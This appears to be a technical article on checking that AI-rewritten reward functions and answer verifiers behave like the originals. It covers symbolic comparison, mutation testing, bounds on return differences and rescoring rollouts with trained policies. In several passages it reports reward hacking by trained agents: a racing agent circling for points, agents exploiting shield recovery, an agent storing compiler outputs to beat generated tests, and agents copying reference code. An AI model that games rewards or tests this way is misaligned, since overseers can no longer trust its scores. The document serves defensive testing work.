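CrossHair's *The Details* shows two seemingly equivalent functions for removing the item at position i from a list. CrossHair reports a difference for the list [9, 0] and position −1, which in Python means the last item. One function leaves the list unchanged and the other turns it into [9, 9, 0]. CrossHair compares changes to the inputs as well as returned values, treats two NaN results as equal, and can require errors to have the same type.

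The method becomes impractical when code has too many paths, and each independent condition can double the number. Twenty conditions can produce about a million paths, and a reward function that checks one condition at each of 1,000 steps has far too many to explore. Long chains of arithmetic on unknown values are also hard for solvers. CrossHair's documentation warns that the tool probably won't find differences in complex code and recommends using it on the smallest possible piece of logic. For reward code, that might be the health check or a single penalty, separated from the physics and GPU code.

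CrossHair needs type annotations and deterministic code. It runs the functions with arbitrary arguments, so using it on a verifier that writes files or starts other programs requires care. By default, CrossHair stops after five consecutive attempts without significant progress. Even if it reports no differences, some may exist on paths it didn't explore.

Even when CrossHair has explored every path, it can miss a change inside an object that it passes to both functions. In an example from the CrossHair repository, one version of a method adds 2 to a stored number and the other adds 4. CrossHair gave both functions the same object, so both used the same version of the method, and it reported that the functions were probably the same. Comparing the two methods directly revealed the difference. Reward code that calls a method such as `state.is_healthy()` could have this problem if the AI also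 rewrote the state class.

Symbolic comparison can also work on compiled programs. *cozy* (Helbling, Leach-Krouse and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check small patches. It looks for final states of the original and patched programs that the same input can reach, then compares them. A full GPU port changes far more code than a small patch, so fuzzing is usually the more practical way to compare the whole reward function.

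## What does side-by-side testing find in verifiers of model output?

Verifiers need different tests than the reward functions of simulated robots do. A verifier's input is free text or a program, which a tool can't generate by drawing numbers from a range. The verifier can only accept or reject that input, so every disagreement between the original and the rewrite changes the reward completely.

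Each disagreement goes in one of two directions, and the two have different costs. A rewrite that accepts more can pay the policy for wrong answers, and one that accepts less can withhold reward from right ones. The original can also be the version at fault, so the tester needs to know whether the answer was right:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rewrite accepts it | The rewrite fixes an error | The rewrite rewards a wrong answer |
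| Only the original accepts it | The rewrite rejects a right answer | The rewrite fixes an error |

Comparing acceptance rates isn't enough. If the rewrite accepts five answers that the original rejects and rejects five that the original accepts, the two rates are identical even though ten rewards have changed.

### Mutating correct answers

Editing a correct answer, which is called text mutation, produces better test inputs than generating random text, because both versions will reject nearly all random text. Some edits keep the answer's meaning and others make it wrong, so the tester knows, without labelling anything by hand, whether a verifier should accept the result.

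Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied 43 kinds of edit to maths answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source maths checker. Both accepted the LaTeX fraction `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it with a full stop at the end. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. An AI that rewrites a verifier's text-cleaning code could easily introduce or remove such errors.

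Another of the four verifiers accepted every answer that was off by one if the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none below that, because it uses a relative tolerance. A test that used only small numbers would miss the fault. The short program below therefore includes 10,000 among its answers:

```python
from collections import Counter

def outcome(verifier, reply, answer):
    try:
        return "accept" if verifier(reply, answer) else "reject"
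    except Exception:
        return "error"

edits = {
    "full stop": lambda a: f"{a}.",
    "new line": lambda a: f"{a}\n",
    "off by one": lambda a: f"{a + 1}",
}

counts = Counter()
for answer in [7, 42, 10_000]:
    for name, edit in edits.items():
        reply = edit(answer)
        old = outcome(original, reply, str(answer))
        new = outcome(rewrite, reply, str(answer))
        counts[name, old, new] += 1
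```

The counts show which edits cause disagreements and in which direction. They also separate errors from rejections. Many verifiers catch their own parsing errors and return a rejection, so the tester has to record those errors inside the verifier to count them separately.

Testing a verifier on obvious mistakes can overstate its reliability, according to *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026). The verifier described in the paper rejected obvious errors in a first audit, but a harder audit found that 9 of 1,200 verdicts differed from the expected ones.

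Mutation also works on files and tables. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) damaged the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks in known ways, such as scaling the numbers, shuffling rows or inserting NaNs. Five of the 40 verifiers accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only each table's row count and minimum value, so it accepted a table in which NaNs had replaced the locations that the task asked for. Rajan had also asked a language model to find ways to cheat these verifiers, but with one attempt per verifier it found none of the five faults.

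### Planted bugs in three kinds of verifier

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested a loose version of each verifier against a strict one. Ray wrote both versions and planted the bugs in the loose ones, so the study can show what paired testing reveals but not how often AI rewrites fail.

The maths verifiers checked answers to simple arithmetic questions. The loose version compared the first number in a reply with the correct answer, so it would accept "I first got 12, but the final answer is 15" if the correct answer was 12. The mutations included contradictory answers, missing answer markers, percentages, numbers written as words, and wrong reasoning followed by a correct answer.

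The second pair checked tool calls, which are a model's requests for another program to do something, such as send an email. The model writes each request in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The loose version checked only that the required fields were present, so it would accept an email to the wrong person, a call to the wrong tool or a request that gave the same field twice. Duplicate fields are a particular risk in a port because Python's standard parser keeps the last value, while a parser in another language may keep the first.

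The third pair checked short Python programs for tasks such as reversing a string or counting vowels. The loose version ran only the tests that the model could see and accepted programs that printed the expected answer instead of returning it. The mutations included endless loops, syntax errors, wrong return types and programs with hard-coded answers to the visible tests.

Ray ran the comparison with ten random seeds, each selecting a different sample of cases. On average, the loose versions accepted 83% of the wrong maths replies, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. However, all the tool calls and programs were wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have done as well on them as the strict versions. Only the maths cases included correct replies, 80 of the 200 in each run. In a smaller experiment with 4 correct programs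 and 16 wrong ones, the loose code verifier accepted all 20, while the strict one accepted only the 4 correct ones.

Ray also added the missing checks one at a time and counted how many wrong outputs still passed:

| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted after each step |
|---|---|
| Maths (120 wrong) | first number in the reply 100 → require an answer marker 28 → reject contradictions 28 → tighten the numerical comparison 0 |
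| Tool calls (500 wrong) | required fields 437 → tool name 374 → field values 187 → extra fields 124 → duplicate fields 62 → nothing except the JSON object 0 |
| Code (100 wrong) | accept printed answers 55 → require a returned value 26 → hidden tests 0 → function name 0 → time limit 0 |

The answer marker had the largest effect for maths, and checking the field values had the largest effect for tool calls. The last two code checks changed no verdicts, because every wrong program had already failed the hidden tests. A rewrite that removed both checks would therefore give the same verdicts on all 100 programs, but without the time limit, an endless loop could stall training. To detect such removals, the tests need at least one input for each check that only that check would reject.

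A tester can use one disagreement between two versions to find more. Ray kept the outputs that only the loose version accepted and mutated them again. After one round, only the loose version accepted each new case. This is useful for exploring a bug, but the 100% disagreement rate is not an estimate of how common the bug is.

Ray then measured how quickly a search using only the reward could find a wrong answer that passed, choosing from a fixed pool of reply templates. With the loose versions, it succeeded within two attempts in 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four attempts in all of them. It never succeeded with the strict versions. These results mostly reflect how many wrong answers the loose versions accepted. If three quarters of the templates were wrong answers that passed, two random draws would find one about 94% of the time. A real rewrite might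 accept far fewer wrong answers, so finding one would take longer.

### Existing checkers also disagree

Ray also ran some of the cases through other people's open-source checkers. Math-Verify and a checker based on SymPy, a Python library for symbolic maths, each checked 100 replies. Both accepted all 40 correct ones. Math-Verify also accepted ten replies that mentioned the correct value without marking it as the final answer, and the SymPy checker rejected them.

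Rejecting those ten replies is reasonable if the prompt asks for a marked final answer, but accepting them may be better if it asks only for the answer. Either way, an AI that replaces one library with the other changes what the policy has to do to earn a reward, even if neither library has a bug.

A change of settings can matter just as much. Xin gave equivalent forms of correct answers to two configurations of Math-Verify, one that reads LaTeX and one that reads only plain expressions, and their verdicts differed on 49.9% of the forms. Xin doesn't count it as a defect if a verifier rejects a format outside its stated scope. A comparison of a rewrite with its original should still report the difference, because the policy may already be using that format. The share of real answers affected could be much smaller than 49.9%, since models don't produce all these forms equally often.

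The third checker in Ray's replay, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls without checking their contents, because it couldn't parse any of them. Its perfect score is therefore misleading. If the original and the rewrite both failed this way, they would agree on all 80 inputs, but the engineer would learn nothing about how either one handles a tool call it can parse.

Any agreement figure therefore needs to be reported with the share of inputs that both versions evaluated, often called coverage. Two of Xin's verifiers disagreed on only 0.4% of the answers that both judged, but one of them returned no verdict on 3,967 of the 31,266 answers, or about 13%. Whether the rewards match on those answers depends on what the training code does when a verifier returns no verdict.

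An incomplete setup can also produce meaningless verdicts, as in *LEGO-RL*. One of Rajan's scripts applied only the parts of a code change that fitted, then ran the tests without raising an error about the rest.

### AI-written tests can reject correct programs

Rajan's audit also measured what happens when an AI makes a verifier stricter. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real Python projects and the projects' tests decide whether each fix passes. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests to catch wrong fixes that were passing. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the developers' own fix, 65 (62%) rejected it. The causes included a wrong import path and a check that required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

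Adding any of those 65 tests would have made the verifier reject a correct answer. The percentage may not apply to current rewrites, because tightening a verifier is a different task from preserving its behaviour and the model is old by late 2026. Still, the result suggests running every known correct answer through the rewrite as a quick first check, before generating any mutations.

Asking a model whether a new test works is a poor substitute for running it. A language model judged whether the tests blocked the wrong fixes they were written for. Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of its "yes" judgments, and 30 of those were wrong.

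### What verifier errors do to a trained model

The harm from wrong verdicts depends heavily on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors may depend on whether the answer is right, but not on anything else about it. Systematic errors depend on some other feature of the answer, such as its format, so the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

Training can tolerate many random errors. In a common method called GRPO, the policy gives several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose the verifier reverses all the verdicts in a group with probability p. Reversing them turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is

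(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, the average is 0.6A, which still pushes the policy in the right direction but more weakly. At p = 0.5, the average is zero, so the verdicts give the policy no useful information.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested the effect of reversed verdicts by training an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. Reversing the verdicts on 20% of the groups of answers lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. These estimates are uncertain, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. Reversing verdicts on individual answers did more damage, and at a rate of 10% the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864.

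*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that even if random errors occur at different rates for right and wrong answers, a policy will still improve as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. It predicts that the errors will mainly affect how fast the policy improves. These results offer little reassurance about a faulty rewrite, because the same code usually makes the same mistake every time. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they note that their experiments don't cover persistent blind spots.

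Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied persistent errors by training two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier with one planted fault at a time. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format delayed learning, but the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a correct verifier.

The models learned even when the verifier rejected every answer that it identified as English. One switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify its answers. Wrongly rejecting answers can therefore change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways without preventing it from learning the task.

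Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful in these experiments. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the correct one, it soon accepted almost everything, and the policy stopped improving. When it accepted any reply containing the word "Certainly", the policy also stopped improving early. When the required word was "python", the policy began to write Python code and invent the code's output, and it lost nearly all its ability to do the sums. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the policy's final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct verifier.

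The error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting close answers on only one side of the correct one, either above or below. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed but produced worse policies than accepting close answers on both sides, probably because it rewarded the model for consistently guessing too high or too low. Low disagreement between an original and a rewrite is therefore weak evidence that the rewrite is safe to train on, and the tester should look for what the disagreements have in common.

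The rewards recorded during training can't reveal wrongly accepted answers either. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved that if all the information about correctness comes from the verifier, the training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. They also trained a small model to replace a sequence of digits, using a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, and some of the model's earlier training examples had copied such hints. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The original verifier could provide the missing information about errors that a rewrite introduces.

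Training studies with real test suites found much smaller effects from wrongly accepting answers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using either the usual three or so tests per task or about a hundred others. The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but models trained with the stronger tests did only 0.20 points better on new tasks, and the difference was probably below 0.75 points. Only about half of the programs that passed the weaker tests and failed the stronger ones were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the stronger tests.

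Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for tests that reject correct fixes and tests that accept wrong ones in SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training models to fix real software bugs. Among the original tasks they sampled for training, 74% of those their 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes. Training on a set of the same size without such tasks raised the model's scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. They then added tests that caught a quarter of the wrongly accepted fixes, but this made no detectable difference, so wrongly rejecting fixes did more harm in this case than wrongly accepting them.

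To reconcile these results, Gupta and Joshi argue that the harm depends mostly on whether the policy can find and repeat the error. The word "python" earned a reward on every question, so the policy could exploit the error by learning one habit. A missing test usually lets through particular wrong programs for one task, which gives the policy less to learn from. The studies with real tests also used fairly small models and short training runs, so they don't rule out greater harm from stronger policies.

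By this reasoning, the most dangerous mistakes in a rewrite are in code that every task shares, such as the function that extracts the final answer. If the extractor accepts any reply that contains the correct number, the policy can learn to answer every question with a long list of numbers. Such a mistake could do great damage even if the generated tests rarely trigger it. A mistake in one task's test data is less urgent, although it can still teach the policy the wrong answer to that task.

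## Why do generated inputs miss states that only a trained policy reaches?

A comparison can run for hours without finding a counterexample and still miss a disagreement that a trained policy meets in every episode. Suppose the generator has probability p of producing an input in the disagreement set, which contains every input on which the original and the rewrite give different results. If the draws are independent, the probability that n of them all miss it is

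(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, 100 draws all miss it 37% of the time, and 1,000 draws all miss it about once in 23,000 runs.

The same formula limits what a clean run can show. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any larger, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so after n clean draws we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The limit is 3% for 100 examples, the default in Hypothesis, and 0.15% for 2,000 draws.

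The rule doesn't directly apply to coverage-guided fuzzing, because guided draws aren't independent. The fuzzer builds each input from earlier ones it kept, so 2,000 inputs may be variations on a few. The chance of finding a particular error also changes as the search continues. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for independent draws substantially understate the remaining risk of a guided run. An engineer who trusted them might stop a run that would need to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

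### The generator and the policy visit different states

Even with independent draws, the probability p that a draw exposes an error depends on the generator, not on the policy. Suppose a rewrite wrongly adds 1 to a robot arm's reward when six conditions hold at once: the gripper is holding a cup, the cup is upright, it is over a shelf, it is within a centimetre of that shelf, the arm is nearly still and the cupboard door is open. If the generator draws these features independently and each condition holds in one draw in ten, all six hold in one draw in a million. The chance that 2,000 draws all miss the bonus is 0.999999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. With three million draws, the chance is still 5%.

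A policy trained to put cups away meets all six conditions near the end of every successful episode. The generator draws each feature separately, while the policy chooses actions that make the conditions hold at the same time, because the task requires it.

Rollouts of random actions are more realistic than generated states, but they also miss states that only a trained policy reaches. In a maze with four possible moves, where reaching the goal takes 12 particular moves in a row, random actions succeed about once in 17 million attempts, while a trained policy succeeds nearly every time. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks of AI-translated simulators have this limit, because a stronger policy reaches states that random rollouts and weak policies never visit, and may reveal differences there.

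### How a difference in reward changes the return

Let Δ be the rewrite's reward minus the original's for a given state and action. If the rewrite doesn't change when episodes end, a fixed policy produces the same rollouts whichever version scores them. The two returns then differ by

Δ₀ + γΔ₁ + γ²Δ₂ + …

where Δ₀ is the difference on the first step, Δ₁ the difference on the second, and so on. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ).

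The visitation distribution describes how often a policy encounters each state and action. Here it gives less weight to later steps, in line with the discount, and its weights add up to 1. Writing J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected return under the original and the rewrite,

J₂(π) − J₁(π) = (average of Δ over π's visitation distribution) / (1 − γ)

The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* derive a more general version that also covers changes to the environment. When a verifier scores a single reply, there are no later steps, so the division by 1 − γ disappears. The rewrite then changes the expected reward by the share of the policy's replies that only the rewrite accepts, minus the share that only the original accepts.

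If |Δ| is at most ε for every state and action, no policy's return can change by more than ε/(1 − γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this limit can't be improved, with the example of an agent that stays in one mis-scored state forever.

Optimising the rewrite can cost twice as much. Let π₁ be the best policy under the original and π₂ the best policy under the rewrite. The loss, measured by the original, is

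J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) = [J₁(π₁) − J₂(π₁)] + [J₂(π₁) − J₂(π₂)] + [J₂(π₂) − J₁(π₂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy does better than π₂ under the rewrite. Each of the other two brackets compares the two versions on a single policy, so it is at most ε/(1 − γ). The loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

If the two versions' rewards never differ by more than ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, a policy that is optimal under the rewrite loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 in discounted return under the original. Suppose the original gives a reward of 1 per step for one job and 0.998 for another, while the rewrite gives 0.999 for both. Training on the rewrite can then produce a policy that does the worse job, which loses 0.002 × 100 = 0.2. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the highest possible return is 100, so a loss of this size rarely matters.

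A small average difference under the generator does not limit how much the policy's return can change. In the cup example, Δ is 1 in one generated state in a million, so the average is 0.000001. But if the policy learns to hold the cup just above the shelf for half of all steps, the average over its visitation distribution is 0.5. With γ = 0.99, its return then changes by 0.5/0.01 = 50, which is half of the highest possible return.

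To limit the policy's average |Δ| using the generator's, an engineer would need to know how differently the two sample states. If the policy visits no state-action pair more than K times as often as the generator does, its average |Δ| is at most K times the generator's. Gleave and colleagues' guarantee for their reward distance includes a similar factor. They note that K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, even if the generator draws every transition equally often. With 1,000 states and four actions, K could reach 4 million. After 2,000 draws with no disagreement, the policy could still spend up to 0.15% × K of its time in the disagreement set, so the test gives no limit once K exceeds about 670.

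### Training moves the policy towards the disagreement

The states a policy reaches also depend on the rewrite. Training maximises the rewritten reward, which is the original reward plus Δ, so it favours states where Δ is positive and avoids those where it is negative. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that testing a reward function on a dataset shows only that it is accurate on that data, and that optimising the reward changes which states the policy reaches.

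A short calculation shows how strong this effect must be. Write D(π) for J₂(π) − J₁(π), the extra return that a policy gets from the rewrite's errors. Since π₂ is the best policy under the rewrite, J₁(π₂) + D(π₂) is at least J₁(π₁) + D(π₁). Rearranging gives

D(π₂) − D(π₁) ≥ J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)

The right-hand side is the loss measured by the original, which is never negative. So if the best policy under the rewrite scores worse on the original by some amount, the rewrite's errors give that policy at least as much extra return.

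Positive and negative errors do different kinds of harm. Suppose a useful job gives a reward of 1 per step under both versions, while standing in a particular corner gives 0.2 under the original and 1.2 under the rewrite. With γ = 0.99, a policy trained on the rewrite goes to the corner and gets a reported return of 120. Its return under the original would be 20, compared with 100 for the useful job. Running the original on the policy's rollouts would then reveal many counterexamples.

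Now suppose the rewrite gives a reward of only 0.5 for the useful job, and both versions give 0.6 for a second job. The policy takes the second job and collects a total reward of 60 instead of 100. Training has led it away from the states where the two versions differ, so rollouts of the finished policy would not show the difference.

A policy has to encounter a positive error before training can reinforce it. In the cup example, learning the real task brings the arm to the shelf, so encountering the error doesn't take luck, and the wrong bonus then rewards staying there.

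Once a policy has found an error, selecting rollouts by reward increases the error's influence on training. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents on a mixture of tasks, reports an early run in which agents in a coding environment copied exposed reference code instead of writing their own. They did this in 12.33% of all rollouts, but in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward.

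### Policies that found rare faults

The best-documented cases come from reward code and environments that people designed, not from AI rewrites, but they still show how far the states a policy reaches can be from those the designers had in mind. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, many of them directly from the researchers involved.

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. A trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but scored 20% more than human players on average. Placing the boat at random positions and checking the points for each hit would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was that the agent could keep hitting the same targets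 instead of finishing the race.

In another case, researchers trained teams of agents to fight in StarCraft II and rewarded them for reducing enemies' health or shields. Some enemies' shields recover over time, so the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

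A rewrite could easily introduce the same fault. Suppose the original gives a reward only when an enemy's shield reaches a new low, and an AI simplifies this to rewarding any drop in the shield. The two versions agree until a shield recovers and falls again, which a trained policy can make happen constantly. A generator finds the difference only if its sequences include damage, recovery and more damage.

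In the most recent case, a policy directly defeated generated tests. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of language-model agents in 147 environments. They audited the environments before training but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run.

In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler, which was scored on a set of test programs. To catch compilers that only stored the right outputs, the scorer also generated altered copies of the programs, but changed only names and spacing. One agent ran an existing compiler on the programs and saved the outputs in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table gave the right output for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. When the researchers also varied redundant parentheses, the way constants were written, and similar details,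 the table failed 98.6% of the time. They concluded that the complete fix was to generate new programs for every build.

In another environment, agents had to write a database server in Rust. One submission was a small Rust program that started a server written in Python. A sandbox should have prevented this, but it had never worked, and the grader silently ran submissions without it. An AI could add a similar fallback while tidying a verifier. The original and the rewrite would agree on every ordinary submission and differ only when the sandbox failed and a program tried something the sandbox should have blocked.

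Zarov and colleagues call the policy "the most thorough auditor" because many kinds of fault first appeared in its rollouts rather than in code review. They didn't run an original and a rewrite side by side, so their figures don't show how many of these faults such a test would have caught.

### False alarms from impossible states

Generators also produce states that no policy can reach, and differences there can be harmless. Suppose the original code gives a bonus if a door is open and the agent has picked up the key. The AI drops the check for the key because the door in this puzzle can't open without it. If the generator sets the two conditions independently, each true half the time, a quarter of its states have an open door and no key. A test with 2,000 draws then reports about 500 counterexamples, none of which can happen in training. A disagreement that can happen in training, but shows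 up in one in a million generated states, would appear in about one such test in 500, and an engineer could easily overlook it among the false alarms.

Skalse and colleagues assume that every state is reachable and note that unreachable states can be removed. Removing them also strengthens the guarantee from Gleave and colleagues, because K is smaller when the generator doesn't draw impossible transitions. In practice, nobody has a complete list of the reachable states in a large simulator, so an engineer has to decide which states to leave out.

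That decision can be wrong. The StarCraft agents broke a simulator that their designers had expected to keep working, and other agents in Dharna and colleagues' collection also did things developers had thought impossible. A state can also become reachable later, for example if someone adds a puzzle that starts with the door open. For this reason, Gleave and colleagues deliberately let their distance evaluate impossible transitions.

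Putting supposedly impossible states in a separate test is therefore safer than deleting them. The main test can then report differences in plausible states without hundreds of false alarms, while the separate test shows which assumptions the rewritten code depends on. In the door example, the engineer would learn that the new code is correct only as long as an open door means the agent has picked up the key.

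### Rare failures are hard to find even with the trained agent

Running a trained policy solves only part of the problem, because the policy may enter some states very rarely. Researchers who test trained agents have a similar problem, although they look for the agent's mistakes rather than differences between two versions of reward code. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a "curse of rarity", in which failures are so infrequent that learning to predict them takes a huge number of samples. Its method first trains a predictor on the failures of a substitute agent in the same environment, then updates the predictor while testing the real agent.

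*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that a nearly flawless agent's rewards are high almost everywhere, so they give little indication of where it might fail. It suggests using harder tasks and choosing tests far from those the agent has already passed. Similarly, when Δ is 0 in nearly every state, its values give little indication of where to search for reward differences.

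*DreamTest* (2026) uses an agent's training records to predict which starting conditions will make the finished agent fail. It notes that a failure recorded during training may no longer occur because the agent has since improved, and that a search starting from known failures may only repeat them. *DreamTest* therefore reruns each case with the final agent and counts only new failures. On average, its best versions found more new failures than the alternatives on all three benchmarks.

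Old rollouts can miss states too. If the original and the rewrite agree on rollouts from a policy saved halfway through training, that result covers only the states this policy visited. After another million steps of training on the rewrite, the policy may reach states that those rollouts don't include.

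## How can trained policies be used to compare the two versions?

A generator rarely produces the states that only a trained policy reaches, so some of the test inputs need to come from trained policies. Rescoring existing rollouts takes the least compute, while training a new policy solely to find disagreements between the two versions takes the most.

### Rescoring stored rollouts

Engineers usually have rollouts saved from earlier training runs on the original. They can run both versions on every stored step and compare the rewards, without simulating or training anything. For a simple reward function, a million steps take less than a minute.

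The records must contain everything the reward code reads. Many training libraries store only the policy's observations, which may not be enough. For example, Ant's observations leave out the torso's horizontal position by default, although the forward reward depends on it. If the reward code keeps flags between steps, the engineer also has to replay each rollout in order from the beginning.

Rollouts from many checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) are better for this comparison than rollouts from the final policy alone, because a good policy stops making the mistakes that some parts of the reward code exist to penalise. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An answer counted as a success only if it was correct and in the required format. The share of the model's answers in that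 format rose from 42% before training to 98% afterwards.

They then measured how often a perfect format checker would rank a random successful answer above a random failed one, counting ties as half. This fell from 92% to 52%, barely better than chance. The checker was as good as before, but 96% of the failed answers now had the right format, so it could rarely tell them apart from successful ones.

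If a rewritten verifier no longer checks the format, it could disagree with the original on only 2% of the final policy's answers, compared with 58% of the untrained model's. The missing check still matters because training on the rewrite would no longer reward the policy for using the format. Comparing the verifiers on 500 rollouts from each of 20 checkpoints is therefore a better test than using 10,000 rollouts from the last checkpoint.

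Stored rollouts from policies trained on the original code are good for finding rewards that the rewrite has lost, because training reinforced the behavior that earns those rewards. They are much less likely to expose rewards that the rewrite added by mistake, since the original code never rewarded the behavior that triggers them.

### Stepping both versions together

Rescoring tests only the reward function. If the AI has also ported the simulator, the engineer can start both simulators with the same seed, give them the same actions and compare the results after every step. This also catches differences in when an episode ends, how flags reset and what the simulator passes to the reward code.

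Gymnasium's *Utility functions* include `check_environments_match`, which compares two environments in this way. It chooses actions at random, so it has the same blind spot as other random rollouts. A short loop can use a trained policy instead:

```python
obs, _ = old_env.reset(seed=seed)
new_env.reset(seed=seed)
done = False
while not done:
    action = policy(obs)
    obs, old_reward, *old_end, _ = old_env.step(action)
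    _, new_reward, *new_end, _ = new_env.step(action)
    assert abs(old_reward - new_reward) <= 0.001
    assert old_end == new_end
    done = any(old_end)
```

The policy receives only the original's observations, so both simulators get the same actions even if their states begin to differ. In physics simulations they usually do, because rounding errors grow each time a foot hits the ground. Widening the tolerance to allow for this could hide a missing reward bonus. It is better to copy the original's state into the port before each step, so that each comparison covers only one step.

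### The environment-translation study

The study of AI-translated simulators by Karten and colleagues shows how matched rollouts work alongside other tests. Their coding agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash Preview, produced fast versions of five environments:

- Pong
- HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner
- EmuRust, a Game Boy emulator that runs Pokémon Red
- PokeJAX, a simulator of Pokémon battles
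- TCGJax, a Pokémon card game

People wrote the prompts and designed the tests, and the agent wrote all the code. The reported cost was about $6 or less per environment, although the PokeJAX figure is extrapolated from five of its roughly 30 modules.

Each translation had to pass four levels of tests. Component tests checked each module alone, and interaction tests checked modules working together. Matched rollouts then compared observations, rewards and episode endings at every step of 100 episodes. Finally, policy transfer tests ran policies in both versions after training them in one. If a translation failed at any level, the agent went back to repair the code.

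PokeJAX was the largest translation, turning more than 100,000 lines of TypeScript into about 55,000 lines of JAX. Component tests caught 68% of its bugs, interaction tests caught 24% and matched rollouts caught 8%. Rollouts might have caught a larger share if the component tests hadn't run first, but the bugs they did catch had got past more than 2,500 smaller tests. The three figures add up to 100%, so policy transfer found no further bugs. The count excludes any bugs that every level missed.

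Matched rollouts are much less useful for working out what has gone wrong. When the agent translated HalfCheetah with only eight end-to-end tests, it hadn't succeeded after 42 iterations. The rollouts failed, but the agent couldn't tell that the cause was, for instance, a wrong sign in the Coriolis force, so it kept rewriting unrelated code. When it had all the levels of tests, component tests caught such errors immediately and it finished in 5 iterations. For Pong, which has much simpler rules, rollout tests alone were enough, and the agent needed 15 iterations instead of 13. Karten and colleagues report only one comparison for each game, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. An engineer comparing reward code can get similar help by logging each reward term separately.

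They chose 100 episodes partly because no new type of bug appeared in PokeJAX after episode 47. That result is reassuring only for the kinds of play that occurred in those episodes. They note that 100 episodes may not test rare events enough, and that they didn't measure how many code branches their tests covered.

### Scoring with both versions during training

Another option is to compute both rewards during a real training run, train the policy only on the original's, and log every mismatch. Mistakes in the rewrite then can't affect the policy, and the test inputs change as the policy improves.

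Software companies use the same method to replace important code. GitHub's *Scientist* (2016) describes a library that the company built while rewriting its code for repository permissions. The library runs the old and new code in random order, returns the old code's result even if the new code crashes, and records any difference in results, errors or running time. GitHub argued that tests alone weren't enough, because real data contains errors that nobody thinks to test and users come to rely on how the old code handles them. Its engineers usually traced a mismatch to the new code, but sometimes to the old code or the data.

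GitHub warns against using the library on code with side effects, such as writing to a database. A verifier that runs a model's program often has side effects, so each version of the verifier needs its own copy of the files. If the two reward functions share a random number generator, running the rewrite changes the numbers the original receives.

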